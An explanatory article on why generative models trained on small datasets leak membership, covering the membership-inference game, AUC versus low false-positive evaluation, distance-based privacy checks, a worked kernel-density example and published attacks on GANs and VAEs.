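# Why small training sets make generative models leak membership

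## Membership, overfitting and distance: the terms needed

A generative model is a computer program that learns from example records, such as photographs, sentences, genomes or rows in a hospital database, and then produces new records of the same kind. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method, in which a designer picks a family of probability distributions and the training procedure searches it for the one that makes the training records most probable on average. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the broader goal as approximating the distribution of the whole population from which the training records came.

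A model that fits a million records also fits the population they came from, because a sample that large resembles the population closely. When the training-set size, n, is only a hundred, the resemblance is poor, and a flexible model can make the records very probable by reproducing them exactly or nearly, without fitting the population. Anyone who reads the output may then be able to work out whose records were in the training set.

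Many organisations publish generated records to protect the people in the original ones. Privacy laws such as the European GDPR and the American HIPAA restrict what hospitals can share. HIPAA lets a hospital release records after removing 18 kinds of identifier, but this does not guarantee anonymity. Zhumagambetov and colleagues describe how researchers compared Washington State's patient data with 81 newspaper reports of people in hospital and identified 35 patients. Synthetic records seem to avoid this problem, because the hospital trains a generator on its patients' records and publishes only what the generator produces. Boudewijn, Panfilo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data* that most generators learn the overall distribution and then sample from it at random, so no synthetic row corresponds to one particular patient.

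### Why membership alone can do harm

Suppose a hospital trains a generator on its cancer patients' records and publishes the synthetic data. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023) imagine an insurance company that obtains this data and wants to know whether a new applicant was one of those patients. If the insurer can establish that the applicant was, it learns that the applicant probably has cancer, even if no column of the synthetic table reveals a diagnosis, because the training set contained only cancer patients.

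A membership leak differs from what anyone may legitimately learn from a study. If a dataset links smoking to heart disease, an insurer can raise the premium of every smoker, including those who never took part. Publishing data is meant to spread such general knowledge. A membership leak hurts only the people who contributed their records.

### The membership game

Researchers measure the risk with a game in which they play both sides. A real record is a member if it was in the model's training set and a non-member if it was not. A membership inference attack is any procedure that guesses whether a record is a member.

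1. **Draw.** The researchers take real records from one population and split them at random. One part, n records, becomes the training set. The other part, the holdout set, stays out of training and supplies the non-members.
2. **Train.** They fit the generator to the members only.
3. **Release.** They generate a synthetic dataset and hand it to the attacker.
4. **Score.** The attacker receives a mixture of members and non-members without labels, and computes a number for each record that should be higher for members. A simple score is the distance from the record to the nearest synthetic record, with a minus sign in front.
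5. **Threshold.** The attacker names as a member every record whose score exceeds some cut-off, and the researchers compare the guesses with the truth.

The random split in the first step is essential. If the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, an attacker could win by telling the hospitals apart, even if the generator had leaked nothing. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) makes this point formally for its own version of the game. When both groups follow the same distribution, the record alone gives no clue to membership, so any success beyond chance must come through the model.

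A black-box attacker sees only the model's output, while a white-box attacker also sees its internals. A publisher can prevent white-box access by keeping the model private. Van Breugel and colleagues argue that a cautious publisher should also assume the attacker has reference data, meaning real records similar to the training data, since nobody can stop an outsider from collecting them.

Ward and colleagues ran eight attacks on the output of nine generators across 57 datasets. The most successful attack came first in only 16.2% of the runs, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

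### Measuring an attack: AUC and the low false-positive rate

At a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of members the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

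An AUC close to 0.5 can still accompany a serious leak. Suppose there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and the generator has produced near-copies of just 50 members. The attack scores those 50 above everyone else and scores the remaining records at random. Each of the 50 always outscores a random non-member, and any other member does so half the time, so the AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. Most readers would take this to mean that the attack nearly failed. But by setting the threshold just below those 50 scores, an attacker correctly identifies 50 patients as members, with no false positives.

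An attack can also do better than chance on average yet fail to identify members with confidence. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested a simple attack on an image classifier, a model that assigns labels to pictures. Given equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack guessed right 60% of the time because it was good at recognising some non-members. But among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or less.

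False accusations matter a great deal because most people are non-members in reality, as Rezaei and Liu (2020) stress in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*. Suppose the insurer has 100,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 are in the hospital's training set. An attack that finds half the members at a false-positive rate of 10% makes 500 correct accusations and 9,900 wrong ones, so fewer than one in twenty is right. Measuring low false-positive rates requires many non-members, because with only 100 of them the smallest rate above zero is 1%.

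### Overfitting, and how far it explains leakage

A model overfits when it fits its training records better than fresh records from the same population. Yeom and colleagues define overfitting as the model's average loss (a measure of how badly it does on a record) on fresh records minus its average loss on training records. For a generator, the natural equivalent is the gap between the probability it assigns to training records and the probability it assigns to fresh ones. Memorization is the extreme form, in which the model outputs copies or near-copies of its training records.

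Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient for membership leakage in classifiers and regressors (models that predict a label or a number). For example, a classifier might label all of its training records correctly but only 80% of fresh ones, a gap of 0.20. The attacker asks the model to label the target record and says "member" if the label is right. This flags every member but also 80% of non-members. The attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is therefore 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20, the same as the gap. More generally, if the loss can never exceed B, an attacker who says "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by B gains an advantage equal to the gap in average loss divided by B.

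The theorem therefore guarantees that any overfitting lets an attacker guess membership better than chance on average, but not that the attacker can identify members confidently. The attacker here wrongly flags 80% of applicants who were not in the training set, so its guesses may be of little use to the insurer.

A model can leak membership without overfitting, however. Yeom and colleagues proved this with a deliberately sabotaged training procedure. The saboteur holds a set of secret keys. For each training record, every key generates a meaningless-looking input and an answer, and the saboteur builds the model to return that answer for that input. On ordinary records the model behaves almost exactly as it otherwise would, so the gap between its performance on training and fresh records hardly changes. An accomplice who has the keys uses them to generate the secret inputs for a target record,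 queries the model and checks the answers. If they all match, the target was almost certainly a member.

The proof assumes a saboteur, which is unlikely in a hospital, so it shows what is possible but not how often it happens. A more ordinary reason not to rely on the gap is that it is an average. A model can reproduce the records of a few unusual patients and handle thousands of others properly, and the average will barely change. Boudewijn and colleagues list outliers and under-represented groups among the records most at risk of memorization.

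### Distance in two directions

For many generators, nobody can calculate the gap in probability. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, note that generative adversarial networks (GANs), a widely used type, provide no formula for how probable a given record is, so an outsider can only look at the samples. The usual substitute is the distance between synthetic and real records, under some rule for measuring it.

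That distance can be measured in either direction. The synthetic-to-real distance is the distance from a synthetic record to the nearest real one. When the real records are the training set, it is the distance to closest record (DCR). The real-to-synthetic distance is the distance from a real person's record to the nearest synthetic one. An attacker targeting a particular person uses the real-to-synthetic distance.

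Synthetic-to-real and real-to-synthetic distances can differ greatly. If a broken generator outputs the same real patient's record a thousand times, every synthetic-to-real distance is zero, while the real-to-synthetic distance is zero for that patient and probably large for everyone else. If a working generator produces a million rows that include one exact copy of a training record, the average synthetic-to-real distance barely changes, but the real-to-synthetic distance for that patient is zero.

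The distance from a synthetic record to the nearest real one shrinks as the real dataset grows, even when nothing leaks, so small distances are easy to misread. Bhattacharyya, Chakrabarti and Chakraborti (2018), in *The average distance of the n-th neighbour in a uniform distribution*, show that for N points scattered evenly at random, the average distance to the nearest neighbour falls in proportion to N^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions. On a flat square with sides of length 1 it is 1/(2√N), so 100 points give 0.05 and 10,000 points give 0.005. Percus and Martin (1998), in *Scaling universalities of kth-nearest neighbor distances on closed manifolds*, derive the same rate for the distance from an arbitrary new point to the nearest of N random sites. A synthetic record is much like such a point if the generator doesn't copy real records. The effect is weaker with more dimensions.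 In ten dimensions, a hundredfold increase in N only reduces the distance to about 63% of its original value. Real data are not evenly scattered, but the direction of the effect is the same.

A distance of 0.005 is therefore unremarkable with 10,000 training records but suspicious with 100. A publisher comparing raw distances would tend to rate the larger training set as riskier, which is backwards if small training sets are the ones that leak.

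Even a distance of zero proves little by itself. Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, note that real datasets contain duplicates, so a faithful synthetic dataset should sometimes match a real record exactly. They also warn against deleting these matches, because if the publisher removes every synthetic row that matches a training record, an attacker can infer that a common-looking record missing from a very large synthetic dataset was in the training set.

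The remedy is a baseline from people the generator never saw. Platzer and Reutterer measure each synthetic record's distance to the training set and to a holdout set of equal size. If the generator has learned only general patterns, about 50% of the synthetic records should lie closer to a training record. The sets need to be the same size because a larger set will contain the nearer neighbour more often by chance. When the sizes differ, *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) replaces the 50% with the training set's share of all the real records. With a 90/10 split, 90% of the synthetic records should therefore lie closer to a training record even if nothing has leaked.

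The distance gap is how much closer synthetic records lie to training records than to holdout records. It can also be measured from the real records to the synthetic ones. Zhumagambetov and colleagues take the average distance from holdout records to their nearest synthetic record and subtract the same average for training records. Both groups are compared with the same synthetic dataset, so a difference in their sizes does not bias the result. If an attacker scores people by their distance to the nearest synthetic record, this gap is the difference between the average non-member's score and the average member's.

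Platzer and Reutterer's share is also an average, so it can hide a small number of copies. If 5% of synthetic records are copies and the rest are harmless, the share is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 52.5%, the same low figure as the AUC of the attack that exposed 50 patients. Meehan and colleagues' measure compares how far synthetic records and fresh real records lie from the training set. They found that copying in one region can cancel out unrealistic records in another, so they divide the data into cells and make the comparison separately in each.

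## A model simple enough to calculate: copying a record and adding noise

For most generators, nobody can work out on paper how much one person's record changes the output. This made-up example is simple enough to calculate, so its figures are calculated rather than measured. A hospital has n patients, and each patient's record is a list of d measurements, such as weight and blood pressure. To make a synthetic record, the hospital picks one of the n real records at random, called the parent, and adds noise to each measurement. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with average zero and standard deviation h, which sets its width.

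Statisticians call the resulting distribution a kernel density estimate. The hospital chooses only the width h. If h is close to zero, the hospital republishes its patients' records almost unchanged. Fitting the training data as closely as possible would push h toward zero because, as Meehan and colleagues point out, the probability density of the training records grows without limit as h shrinks.

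To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the hospital has rescaled every measurement to have a population average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the measurements are Gaussian and independent. Let |x|² be the sum of the squared measurements in a record x. It is 0 for a patient who is exactly average on every measurement, and its population average is d, the number of measurements. With ten measurements, a typical patient has |x|² of about 10.

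### How much one member adds

The generator's density at a point measures how often it produces records close to that point. Here the density is the average of n bell-shaped bumps, one centred on each training record. For a member whose record is x, we can compare the density at x from the member's own bump with the density at x from the other n − 1 bumps.

1. **The member's own bump.** The bump is at its highest at x, where its height is (2πh²)^(−d/2). Since the hospital picks this member one time in n, the contribution is that height divided by n.
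2. **Another patient's bump.** The other patient's record varies around the average with variance 1, and the noise adds variance h². Averaged over everyone who might have been in the dataset, the bump therefore has the shape of a Gaussian with variance 1 + h². Its average height at x is (2π(1+h²))^(−d/2) · exp(−|x|²/(2(1+h²))).
3. **The comparison.** There are n − 1 other patients, each with weight 1/n. Dividing the first contribution by the sum of the others, and treating n − 1 as n, gives the member's trace:

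trace = (1/n) · ((1+h²)/h²)^(d/2) · exp(|x|²/(2(1+h²)))

A trace of 0.1 means that the density at the member's record is 10% higher than the other patients alone would make it, and a trace of 1 means that it is twice as high. With h = 0.5, (1+h²)/h² equals 5. For ten measurements, the trace is then 5⁵/n = 3,125/n at the centre of the population and about 171,000/n for a typical record. For two measurements, it is 5/n and about 11/n respectively. The last column of the table is for a patient with |x|² = 20, which about 3% of the population exceeds.

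| n | d = 2, centre | d = 2, typical | d = 10, centre | d = 10, typical | d = 10, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 31 | 1,700 | 93,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 3.1 | 171 | 9,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0011 | 0.31 | 17 | 930 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005 | 0.000011 | 0.0031 | 0.17 | 9.3 |

In every column the trace falls in proportion to 1/n, because the hospital picks each patient less often as the dataset grows. With two measurements, 100 patients are enough to hide a typical member fairly well, but with ten measurements, 10,000 are far too few. An attacker who could compare the generator's density with the population's, as in the density-ratio attack of van Breugel and colleagues, would find the generator's density at a typical member's record to be about 18 times what the other patients' bumps alone would produce.

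Step 2 averages over all the datasets the hospital might have had, and for small n this average is misleading. In a few datasets, another patient happens to be almost identical to the member, and these rare cases raise the average contribution of the other patients. In most datasets the other patients contribute less than this average, so the member stands out more. *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (Biroli and Mézard, 2024) derives the dataset size at which the average becomes reasonably accurate. For a typical record with h = 0.5 and d = 10, its condition gives about 1,400 patients, although it is exact only in the limit of large n and d. The table's "typical" figures for 100 and 1,000 patients therefore understate how much the member stands out in most datasets.

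### Why the required n explodes with dimension

The trace of a typical member reaches 1 when n is about 3.3^d, so each additional measurement multiplies the number of patients needed by 3.3. Two measurements require 11 patients, ten require 171,000, and twenty require 29 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

This happens because patients who resemble the member in every measurement become rarer with each measurement added. Accuracy falls for the same reason. *The curse of dimensionality*, an online statistics text, tabulates how many records a kernel density estimate needs to match the accuracy guaranteed by 100 records in one dimension. It needs 631 records in three dimensions and more than 60,000 in eight.

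Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, obtain the same exponential growth for diffusion models, which are neural networks that generate data from noise. Their result covers the idealised case where the network fits its training set perfectly. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives an exponential requirement for discrete data as well.

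### Why unusual patients are more exposed

The trace also grows with |x|². With ten measurements, a typical patient's trace is 55 times that of a patient at the centre, and the unusual patient's is 55 times the typical patient's. With a million records, the unusual patient's trace is still 9.3.

*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) explains such differences by local coverage, the probability that a new record from the population falls within a small ball around a given point. Multiplying this probability by n gives the expected number of training records in the ball. If that number is well below 1, a training record at that point is probably alone in its ball. In the hospital example, with 10,000 patients and a ball of radius 1.6, a record at the centre has about 91 others in its ball on average, a typical record has 1.6, and the unusual record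 has 0.025. The generator smooths over many patients around the central record, but around the unusual record it reproduces a single patient.

A model can therefore be safe for some members and dangerous for others. For example, Merger and Goldt found that diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, were more likely to copy pictures with few near neighbours in the training set.

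### What happens to the distances

A synthetic record differs from its parent only by the noise, so the distance between them is typically h√d, or about 1.6 for h = 0.5 and d = 10. Its distance from one unrelated patient is typically √((2+h²)d), or about 4.7. Distance alone may still not identify the parent, because the hospital has many unrelated patients and one of them may be closer by chance. For any particular one, the chance is about 1 in 1,700.

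The table gives the median distance from a typical synthetic record to the nearest of n unrelated patients and the average number of unrelated patients who are closer to that record than its parent is.

| n | Distance to nearest unrelated patient | Unrelated patients closer than the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 600 |

With 100 patients, the nearest training record is the parent at least 94% of the time, and the DCR is about 1.6. With a million, the nearest record is almost always another patient's, and the DCR is about 1.0. The raw DCR is misleading here too, because it is smaller for the million patients even though the link between a synthetic record and its parent has practically disappeared. In a holdout set of equal size, the nearest record is 2.6 away with 100 patients, clearly farther than the parent. With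 a million, it is about 1.0 away, the same as the nearest training record.

Measures of similarity based on angles have the same weakness. According to *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026), the highest similarity between a generated record and any of n training records grows like √(2 log n / d), even if the generator had no access to them.

An attacker can use distance to guess membership. The hospital publishes n synthetic records, and the attacker flags a person as a member if their record lies within 1.6 of any of them. Among people with typical records, the attacker flags 44% of members and about 1% of non-members when n is 100. These shares rise to 50% and 12% when n is 1,000, and to 84% and 71% when n is 10,000. When n is a million, the attacker flags almost everyone, member or not, and so learns almost nothing.

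The attack misses more than half of the members when n is 100, partly because the hospital chooses parents at random. Each of the 100 picks misses a given patient with probability 0.99, so 37% of patients are never picked and don't affect the published data. This accidental protection mostly disappears if the hospital publishes 500 synthetic records instead of 100. With the same training set and noise, almost every patient is then a parent at least once, and the attacker flags 94% of members and 6% of non-members.

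### Is it still copying when n is large?

Every synthetic record in this example is a real patient's record plus noise, however many patients the hospital has. Li, Chen and Li (2024) argue in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model* that a kernel density estimate can come as close as one likes to the true population and still fail to generate anything new, because it only blurs existing records.

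Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, judge a generator by its output distribution, not its procedure. They count a synthetic record as a copy if it falls in a small region around a training record where the generator places much more probability than the population does. A kernel density estimate may produce many copies when the training set is small, but the excess probability around each training record eventually disappears as the set grows.

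For membership, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition is the relevant one because an outsider sees only the output. Suppose an attacker has the whole training set and compares it with a typical synthetic record that has ten measurements and was generated with h = 0.5. The odds that the record came from its true parent rather than from one of the other patients are about 3,125 to n. With 100 patients, the attacker can be almost certain of the parent. With a million, the odds are about 1 to 320, and the record reveals almost nothing about any one patient. Li and colleagues' objection still matters to anyone who wants a generator to produce novel images, but it does not imply that the patients are identifiable.

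### Smoothing protects members but distorts the data

The hospital cannot easily find more patients, but it can add more noise. The next table varies h for ten measurements and 1,000 patients. Because noise distorts the synthetic data, the last two columns show the standard deviation of each synthetic measurement, which should be 1, and the synthetic correlation between two measurements whose true correlation is 0.8.

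| h | Trace of a typical member | Standard deviation (should be 1) | Correlation (should be 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 157,000 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 171 | 1.12 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.41 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 2.24 | 0.16 |

With 1,000 patients, no width in the table gives both good protection and good data. At h = 2 the members are well hidden, but the relationship between the two measurements is hardly noticeable. At h = 0.25 the data are nearly right, but the members are completely exposed.

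A publisher who cares only about accuracy will choose a width that exposes members. Biroli and Mézard looked for the width that brings the estimate closest to the true population in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For Gaussian data with many dimensions, they found that the best width always lies in the range where a few nearby training records dominate the density. For 1,000 patients and ten measurements, their formula gives a width of about 0.5, at which the trace is 171. The formula is only approximate at ten dimensions, so the best width may be somewhat larger, but even at h = 0.6 the trace is about 30.

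Some distance checks would also miss the leak at this width. Meehan and colleagues show that when a publisher chooses the width that makes fresh records most probable, synthetic records lie roughly as far from the training set as fresh real records do, so a test that compares those two distances detects little or no copying. Platzer and Reutterer's holdout comparison still reveals the leak, because the parent is in the training set but not the holdout set.

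Common measures of data quality do even worse. Meehan and colleagues generated two-dimensional data with noise widths from 0.001, which practically copies the training records, to 10. Three popular methods of comparing real with generated data gave almost the same result for the best width and every smaller one. A publisher who relied on them could not have distinguished a good generator from one that reproduced its training records.

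With more patients, the hospital can use less noise, but how much less depends on the number of measurements per patient. Rearranged for this example, Biroli and colleagues' formula gives the noise width below which a typical synthetic record points to its parent more strongly than to all the other patients combined: h = 1/√(n^(2/d) − 1), for n patients and d measurements. With ten measurements, this is 0.58 for 1,000 patients and 0.26 for a million. With 500 measurements and 10,000 records, which Biroli and Mézard give as a realistic size for image data, it is about 5.2. The noise would then have to be five times as large as the natural variation between records, which would make the synthetic records useless.

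Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that no fixed rule for setting h from n protects every dataset. For any such rule and any n, there is some population for which, with probability at least one third, at least a tenth of the generated records are copies. The intuition is that a width of 0.5 blurs records that lie 1 apart but does almost nothing to records that lie 100 apart.

### What the example leaves out

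The hospital's generator stores and reuses every training record, but other models retain much less. Suppose the hospital instead fitted a single ten-dimensional Gaussian, estimating ten averages and 55 variances and covariances, and sampled from it. By the usual large-sample approximation, including a patient raises the fitted density at that patient's own record by about 65/n on average. With 1,000 patients this is 6.5%, compared with a factor of 171 for the kernel estimate at h = 0.5. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) draws the same contrast and adds that an outlier can still noticeably affect a fitted Gaussian. However, a single Gaussian describes the patients well only if the population has that shape.

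Neural networks lie somewhere between these extremes. A diffusion model that fitted its training set perfectly would behave like the hospital's generator, but *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) emphasizes that real diffusion models do not match this ideal. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) reports that practical training usually ends with a smoother estimate that hardly depends on which records were in the training set, and that copying disappears long before n becomes exponentially large in d. The exponential figures above are therefore far too pessimistic for many real networks, although a large network trained for a long time on few records can come close to the ideal fit.

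Real data also differ from independent Gaussian measurements. Weight, height and waist size vary together, so ten columns may amount to far fewer independent ones, and other patients then lie closer than the example assumes. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) uses this kind of low-dimensional structure to explain how diffusion models can learn images from far fewer examples than the worst-case theory requires. But real populations also contain small groups and extreme outliers that a Gaussian does not, and the example may understate the risk for those patients.

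## GANs trained on 64 to 20,000 records

Researchers cannot calculate one record's trace in a neural network as they can in the hospital's generator, so they have to train the network on datasets of different sizes and attack each version. The first large experiments of this kind used GANs, which produced the most realistic synthetic images of the late 2010s.

A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a synthetic record. The discriminator receives synthetic and training records and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two kinds better, and adjusts the generator to produce records that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real. The generator never receives a real record, so everything it learns about the training set comes through the discriminator. Developers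 normally keep the generator and discard the discriminator.

This indirect route does not rule out copying. Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *PrivGAN*, note that the ideal generator in the original GAN game exactly reproduces the distribution of the training set. With 64 training faces, that generator would produce only those 64 faces. Real training falls short of this ideal, and the experiments measure the gap.

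### Attacks that use a discriminator

Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) published the first membership inference attacks on generative models in *LOGAN*. Their white-box attacker has access to the GAN's discriminator, runs each candidate record through it, and labels the highest-scoring ones as members. The discriminator is trained repeatedly to classify the training records as real, so if it overfits, it scores them higher than real records it wasn't trained on. In some tests, this attack identified every member.

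The black-box attacker has only synthetic records. It trains a second GAN on them and uses the new discriminator to judge which real records were in the original training set. If the original generator has overfitted, its output resembles the training records more than other real ones, and the second discriminator picks up this difference. With some extra knowledge of the data, the attacker identified up to about 80% of the training set.

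### Measuring the distance to the nearest sample

A simpler attack needs no training at all. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *GAN-Leaks*, proceed as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 synthetic records from the generator.
2. Find the one nearest to the target record. For medical and location data, the distance is the sum of squared differences. For images, the attack adds a measure of visual similarity from a neural network.
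3. Name the target as a member if this distance is below some threshold.

The attack assumes that a generator is more likely to produce records like its training records than like others. The attacker therefore wants to know the generator's density at the target, but a GAN provides no formula for it. Chen and colleagues approximate it with a kernel density estimate like the one in the hospital example, except that the bumps are centered on synthetic records instead of real ones. The height of each bump at the target is exp(−L), where L is the distance between the synthetic record and the target. A sample at L = 2 contributes e⁸, or about 3,000, times as much as one at L = 10. The nearest sample usually dominates the sum, and Chen and colleagues saw almost no difference when they included more.

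An image's distance to the nearest generated sample depends on how simple the image is, as well as on whether it was in the training set. Any face generator will produce something close to a plain portrait, even one it never trained on, while a cluttered or unusual picture will be far from every sample even if it was in the training set. Chen and colleagues correct for this by training a reference GAN on similar but separate data. They measure the target's distance to the nearest sample from each GAN and subtract the reference GAN's distance from the original GAN's. A plain portrait is close to both sets of samples, so its score is near zero. An unusual member is closer to the output of the GAN that trained on it, so its score is negative.

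Since exp(−L) stands for density, subtracting the distances amounts to dividing one density by the other, so the corrected score roughly approximates the density ratio that van Breugel and colleagues' attack estimates directly. Chen and colleagues also derive the score from Bayes' rule. In their derivation, the best possible attacker compares how well the model reproduces the target with how well models trained without the target reproduce it. They use a single reference GAN in place of all those other models.

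### What happened as the training set grew

Chen and colleagues ran the attack on three kinds of data. The faces were celebrity photographs from CelebA, which they shrank to 64 × 64 pixels. The medical data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, and had 1,071 yes/no entries per patient. The location data recorded where Instagram users in New York had checked in, with 4,048 numbers per user. PGGAN and WGAN-GP are general-purpose GANs, and medGAN is designed for patient records. The table gives the AUC of the attack without the reference correction.

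| n | Faces, PGGAN | Faces, WGAN-GP | Medical, WGAN-GP | Medical, medGAN | Check-ins, WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 8,192 | – | – | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
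| 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.51 | – | – | – |

When a GAN is trained on a few hundred faces, the attack separates members from non-members almost perfectly. Most of the drop in its success comes between 1,000 and 4,000 training images, and at 20,000 the attack does little better than guessing. Each face has 12,288 numbers, so a kernel estimate would need far more than 20,000 records to hide a member. These GANs evidently smooth over their training records much more than the hospital's generator does.

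The attacker always draws 20,000 samples, which is over 300 per member when n is 64 but only one per member when n is 20,000. This difference explains at most a little of the fall, although having fewer samples per patient did weaken the attack in the hospital example. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of samples to 100,000 in a separate test on PGGAN with 20,000 faces, the AUC of the corrected attack rose only from 0.54 to 0.55.

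The AUC falls sooner for the check-ins than for the faces. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results on non-image data to how closely members resemble non-members. The check-in records may also be simpler than their 4,048 numbers suggest, because the researchers filled the gaps between a user's check-ins with straight lines.

medGAN leaks much less than WGAN-GP on the same patients, and the reason is less clear. Poor output could explain it, as Chen and colleagues suggest for two other GANs that resisted their attack. Part of the leak is also hidden from an attacker who can only draw samples. With 64 patients, the AUC against medGAN is 0.78 from samples alone and 0.99 with access to the generator itself.

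An AUC of 0.51 does not prove that all 20,000 faces are safe. The AUC would also be 0.51 if the generator had copied 400 of its training images and leaked nothing about the rest, much like the earlier example of the 50 copied patients. Chen and colleagues do not report true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, so their results cannot rule this out.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the decline. In *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022) proved an upper limit on the advantage (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) of any attacker who sees only samples, even infinitely many. Under their assumptions, which include nearly perfect training, the limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the training set size, so it halves each time n grows 16-fold. The measured AUC falls much faster than that between 1,000 and 4,000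 faces, which is consistent with the theorem because an attack can perform worse than the upper limit.

### Counting the samples within a radius

Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks Against Generative Models*, had already proposed a related attack. It draws up to a million or more samples and scores each candidate by the share of them that lie within a fixed radius. The choice of radius matters a great deal, and the best rule they found was to use the median of the candidates' distances to their nearest samples. Exactly half of the candidates then have at least one sample within the radius, and the attacker names that half as members. With this rule, the counting attack picks the same candidates as an attack based on nearest distance alone.

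Hilprecht and colleagues also varied the training-set size for a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator that learns to compress records and reconstruct them. They trained it on images of handwritten digits and tested each attack on 100 members and 100 non-members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training images | Accuracy for single records | Accuracy for sets of 100 |
|---|---|---|
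| 6,000 | 60% | 99.75% |
| 12,000 | 57% | 95% |
| 24,000 | 51% | 58% |

In the last column, the attacker receives the 100 members as one group and the 100 non-members as another, and must decide which group was in the training set. Hilprecht and colleagues had in mind a regulator who suspects that a company trained a model on a particular dataset without permission. The regulator picks the 100 records with the highest scores and chooses the group that supplied most of them. By chance, about 50 of these would be members, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. At 6,000 images the number is about 60, nearly three standard deviations higher, so the regulator is almost always right about the dataset even when the leak is too weak to expose any one person.

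### The safe size depends on what the attacker holds

The AUC figures for the largest GAN-Leaks training sets look reassuring only if the attacker has nothing but samples and makes no correction. The next table compares three levels of access at those sizes. The first two results columns include the reference correction. An attacker with the generator can search for the input that produces the closest possible copy of the target, instead of relying on random samples. The last column shows the discriminator attack of Hayes and colleagues.

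| Data and model | n | Samples only | Generator | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, PGGAN | 20,000 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Medical, WGAN-GP | 8,192 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Medical, medGAN | 8,192 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Check-ins, WGAN-GP | 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

For the medical records with WGAN-GP, 8,192 patients are nearly enough to defeat an attacker with samples but do almost nothing against one with the discriminator. The discriminator trained directly on the patients' records, whereas the generator received information about them only second-hand. (The face figures come from a version of the experiment in which the training set contained every photograph of each chosen person, which makes the attack slightly easier.)

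Most publishers avoid the worst case by deleting the discriminator. Releasing the generator is more common, because researchers often share trained models so others can check their work. For the faces, releasing the generator is enough to raise the AUC from 0.54 to 0.68.

The reference correction also raises the training-set size needed to resist the attack. With 4,096 check-in users, the uncorrected attack scores 0.50, the same as guessing, so a publisher who tested only that attack would have concluded that 4,096 users were enough. The corrected attack scores 0.65. With 2,048 patients and WGAN-GP, the correction raises the AUC from 0.68 to 0.84.

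### An attack that improves with more data

*TableGAN-MCA* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite relationship between training-set size and attack success. The attacker has only a synthetic table and no particular target, and tries to identify which synthetic rows exactly match training rows. Such matches are common in tables with few columns. In a test with a training set of 31,655 US census records, 16.9% of the synthetic rows matched a real row.

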